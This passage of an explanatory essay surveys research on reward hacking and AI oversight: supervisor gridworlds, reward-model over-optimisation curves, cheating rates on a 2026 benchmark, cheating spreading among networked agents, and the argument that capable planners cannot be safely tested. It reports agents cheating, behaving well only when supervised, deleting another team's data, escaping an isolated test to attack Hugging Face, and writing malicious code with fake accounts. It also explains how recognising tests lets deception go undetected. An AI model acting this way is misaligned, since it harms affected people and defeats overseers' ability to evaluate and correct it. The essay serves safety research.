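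They think the models are competent enough to find a rewarding shortcut at once, so the models never try the intended route. One of the 2017 algorithms began with completely random moves, so it could not have failed this way. The three smaller models also learned to walk into the water on the island, apparently because they mistook it for the goal and a quick death loses fewer points than long wandering. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the real goal, but not reliably.

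On the supervisor grid, the failure seems to have changed as the models grew. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model earned about 25 visible points and 10 hidden ones in two runs out of three. The 14-billion-parameter model earned about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones. The gap is 15 points for both. Since the penalty is 30 points and half of the episodes have no supervisor, both models must have taken the shortcut in nearly every unsupervised episode. An agent that also took it in every supervised episode would incur the visible penalty half the time and average less than 35 visible points. The larger model earned more than that, so it had apparently learned to avoid the shortcut when the supervisor was present.

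Çağatan and Zhao don't draw this conclusion. Their figures are approximate, and the larger model hadn't finished training. But if the calculation is right, the agent with the better hidden score behaved well only under supervision. Leike and colleagues designed this grid to detect that failure.

### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

A trend across sizes is more useful if it is smooth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a smooth one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model learns to predict human ratings and then replaces the human raters in training. To avoid collecting huge numbers of human ratings, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller ones on its ratings. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked its score from the large one, which they treated as the true score.

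Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's answers have moved from where they started. When Gao and colleagues picked the best of n answers, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and when they used reinforcement learning, it followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases, the true score rises, peaks and then falls, even while the small reward model's score keeps improving.

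Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. When we pick the best of n answers, the true score peaks at 1 at a distance of d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. With 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the true score has fallen to 0.75. With 24 million, it is back to 0. Halving β with a better reward model would double both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs.

Gao and colleagues found that α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer could estimate them for untested sizes. Çağatan and Zhao note that later researchers found similar over-optimisation in methods without a separate reward model. But coding agents now learn largely from tests and other automatic checks, and a true score for a month-long build is much harder to get. The hidden tests in SpecBench are a partial substitute for a true score, but its gaps were only loosely related to program size.

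In the same year, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, reported that more capable agents often earned more of a faulty reward and less of the true one, and that in some cases their behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability. One agent controlled a car joining a motorway. Its reward was the average speed of all the cars, although the designers wanted short journeys. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road because merging slowed the other cars down. If nine cars travel at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average speed is 27, which is higher than if all ten slow to 25.

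Later evidence for such jumps is mixed. Harris and simonsdsuo's maze agents seemed to gain their trapping option abruptly, but the boat-race loop appeared in agents of every size that Çağatan and Zhao trained.

An agent's behaviour can change suddenly even when its capability improves gradually. Suppose honest work earns a coding agent 0.6 units of reward on average, while a hack earns 1 unit if it works and nothing if it doesn't. An agent that always picks the option with the higher expected reward never hacks when the hack's chance of success is below 60%, and always hacks when it is above. If that chance rises steadily from 10% to 50% over several generations of models, the hacking rate stays at zero, and nobody could tell from it that the agents are getting closer to the threshold.

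A researcher could anticipate the change by measuring the chance of success directly, for example by instructing copies of each model to hack and counting how often they succeed. If the researcher knows roughly where the threshold is and the models really try, the success rates will show whether successive models are approaching it. This method can't be used for hacks that nobody has thought of.

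### Robustness and cheating across current models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues tested models of many sizes on classification tasks while attackers altered the inputs to cause mistakes. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. In adversarial training, where a model practises on successful attacks, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power for the same benefit.

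Howe and colleagues found that attackers' success rate rose smoothly as they used more computing power. For every model in the study, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. The researchers think that larger models with adversarial training might still give defenders the advantage in the long run, but this extrapolates beyond all the models they tested. The prediction could be right, but a developer can't use it as a guarantee until defenders have actually gained the advantage.

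Cheating by agents may not follow a single curve that can be extrapolated. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking benchmark. The benchmark shows how often each of 20 models cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further figures from it.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
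|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

One of the scenarios closely resembles the box gridworld. An agent had to free up space in shared file storage, and it deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. In the gridworld, an agent can save two steps by pushing the box into a corner, where the box is permanently stuck.

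The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences don't simply follow capability. Models released within a few weeks of each other differ by a factor of more than 20, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than the earlier Claude Opus 5. SpecBench and the Reward Hacking Benchmark also didn't show that more capable models consistently hack more.

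The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in July. Every model in its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attempted to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend as capability increased. The Institute thinks that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. This is encouraging, because developers can change how they train a model. But if a developer does change the training, a low rate of cheating in one model is weak evidence about the next.

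A falling rate of cheating may not mean lower risk either. If a new model cheats half as often but each successful cheat does ten times the damage, the expected damage is five times as high. AISI also treats its rates as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some attempts. A measured rate could therefore fall because models hide their cheating better, even if they cheat just as often.

### From one agent to many

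Companies also scale up by running more agents, and Leike and colleagues left out problems involving several agents because they were hard to express as gridworlds. Vaid (2026) studied such problems in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

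In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Suppose each agent that sees an act of cheating has a 44% chance of copying it. Each act then leads to 0.88 new ones on average if two other agents see it, so cheating dies out, but to 1.32 if three see it, so cheating spreads. A company could move from the first case to the second just by letting its agents read more of each other's work, with no change to the model, and a thousand clean runs by single agents would not have revealed the risk.

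### Agents that nobody can test safely

All these studies assume that researchers can learn something from testing an agent. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that this assumption will fail for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which choose plans for their effect on a goal over a long period. Michael Cohen also led the work on the sealed-room agent BoMAI, and his four co-authors on the article include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

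Cohen and colleagues argue that testers can't both safely and reliably find out whether a capable planner would escape human control if it could. If they give the agent a real opportunity to escape, the test itself is dangerous. If they don't, the agent may see that an attempt would fail and behave well until it has a better chance, even if it doesn't realise that anyone is testing it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

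Recent events support the first half of the dilemma. Faisal describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Agents escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Semafor reported that in another safety test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code and created fake accounts to urge a human developer to include the code in a project. AISI once mistakenly set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's systems. These agents were far less capable than the ones Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

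*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains how training could produce an agent that passes tests without being safe. If breaking a rule earns more reward than obeying it, even after the penalties for getting caught, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle. An agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks can then learn to obey only during alignment training. The 14-billion-parameter model on the supervisor grid may be a very small-scale example of this.

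How soon tests become useless depends on how reliably an agent recognises when it should behave. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and a deceptive agent misbehaves in every test it fails to recognise. Suppose also that the agent passes 1,000 independent tests.

| Share of tests a deceptive agent recognises | Chance that it passes all 1,000 | Chance that an agent which passed is deceptive |
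|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 0.0005% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Tests are still excellent evidence if an agent recognises them 99% of the time, but almost worthless if it recognises them 99.99% of the time. Agents could therefore get gradually better at recognising tests while the tests lost almost all their value within a generation or two.

### What intermediate systems could add

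People who favour testing can reply that developers don't have to go straight from a toy agent to such a planner. Agents that try to hide their aims but do it badly should appear before any that can do it perfectly. The high cheating rates in current tests show that many models don't hide much yet. If progress is gradual, developers could study these agents while mistakes would still do limited harm, and stop before the tests are no longer useful.

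This reply depends on there being enough steps in between. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that capabilities won't make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. That is reasonable, but it allows for very fast progress if research effort grows quickly. The assumption also covers only capabilities, and Pan and colleagues found that behaviour can change abruptly even when capability increases in small steps.

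Cohen and colleagues could also answer that an intermediate agent may behave well only because it has not yet had a reason to misbehave. Tests on intermediate systems are much better at exposing a failure than at ruling one out. Developers can still learn more from these tests than a pass rate. METR (2024) recommended continuous, evenly spaced measures of dangerous capability instead of a single threshold, so that developers can fit trends and state their safety margins in the same units. A developer could record the trend's prediction for the next model before testing it. If the prediction failed, the developer would have reason to stop relying on the trend, even if the new model looked safer than expected.

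The most useful trend to track may be how well the tests detect misbehavior. At each level of capability, a developer could deliberately train an agent to misbehave whenever it expects to go undetected, then give it to a separate team along with several normal agents. If the team found the bad agent every time in one generation and only half the time in the next, the developer would know that its tests were becoming less effective. The exercise would have to be limited to agents that could do little harm if they escaped. It could also make the tests look better than they are, because an agent that learned to deceive on its own might be harder to catch than one trained to deceive.
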